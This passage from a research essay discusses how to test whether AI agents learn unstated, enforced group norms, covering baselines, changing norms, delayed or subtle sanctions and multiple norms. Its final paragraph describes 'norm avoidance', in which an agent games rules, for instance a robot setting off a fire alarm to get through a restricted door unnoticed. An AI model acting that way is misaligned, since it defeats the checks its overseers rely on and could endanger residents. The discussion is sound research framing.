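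A fuller test could use the care home again. Residents who share a television need a rule for who picks the channel, and several rules would be sensible, such as deferring to the oldest resident or taking turns. An experimenter could build one community for each rule, identical in every other way, and have the members object to violations.

The experimenter would first record what the newcomer does with no community to learn from. Suppose it defers to the oldest resident in 80% of trials and takes turns in 10%. If it then complied perfectly in a community that defers to age, its compliance would have risen by only 20 points. If it complied in 70% of trials in a community that takes turns, the rise would be 60 points, which is much better evidence of learning.

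Researchers could measure the value of background knowledge by adding a pointless rule, such as letting whoever wears green choose. Before it meets the community, the newcomer should be equally unlikely to follow the green rule and the turn-taking rule. If it then needs three objections to learn to take turns and ten to learn the green rule, knowing what rules are usually for has reduced the number of objections it needs by seven.

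### Changing norms, quiet sanctions and several rules at once

NormGym's hidden norm never changes during a run, and no environment from 2025 or 2026 seems to test a newcomer by switching an unstated, enforced norm partway through an episode.

Research on how norms change has mostly studied groups rather than individual newcomers, as in Bin Tareaf's experiments with stubborn minorities. Leibo and colleagues argue that a critical mass of agents acting together can shift an established convention, but that one agent sets too weak a precedent. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), simulated agents choose between two behaviours by watching their neighbours, with no rules or sanctions. None of this work shows how quickly a newcomer would notice that the group has started punishing different behaviour.

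NormGym could test whether belief in an old norm slows the learning of a new one by changing the norm at step 100 and comparing the existing newcomer with one that arrives at that step. If the later arrival learns the new norm sooner, the old belief is slowing the first newcomer down.

A newcomer would probably find a dropped rule harder to notice than an added one. An added rule brings new penalties, while a dropped rule only leaves the newcomer with an overly strict belief. Sol kept one such belief through 173 moves that contradicted it.

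Delayed sanctions make it harder to identify the forbidden act. Suppose a newcomer performs 20 kinds of act, one of them forbidden, and each penalty arrives late enough that any of six kinds could have caused it. After the first penalty, five permitted kinds remain as possible causes. If the other acts vary at random, on average about $5 \times 5/19 \approx 1.3$ remain after the second penalty and about 0.3 after the third. A single immediate penalty would be enough to identify the forbidden kind.

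Sanctions can also be hard to recognise. SCENE has six kinds, including direct criticism, mockery and silence. Models apologised or changed course after 80.4% of direct criticisms but only 61.4% of mocking imitations. By contrast, Wynn and colleagues' "No response." is clearly a refusal.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a setting with several norms and a slower sanction. Agents compete for a limited total reward and can report one another. A report may lead to an agent's removal, after which it earns nothing. Removal may deter the others, but it comes too late for the offender to learn from. The agents are given the norms in their prompt, so they don't have to discover them. A newcomer that did have to discover them couldn't treat every report as evidence of a norm, because agents also have a motive to report innocent rivals.

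SCENE and NormGym each test one norm at a time, but Jacniacki and Bilski point out that real groups have many, some of which conflict or apply only to certain members. If Opus 5 had to follow five compatible norms on the same errand, with an independent 55.3% chance of following each, it would follow all five about $0.553^5 \approx 5\%$ of the time.

Real rules also have exceptions, which an agent may exploit. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls one form of this "norm avoidance", in which an agent games the norms, for instance by creating the conditions under which a rule no longer applies. If the care home lets staff use the garden door only during a fire alarm, a robot could set off the alarm to get through. A program that counted only uses of the door outside an alarm would record no violation.
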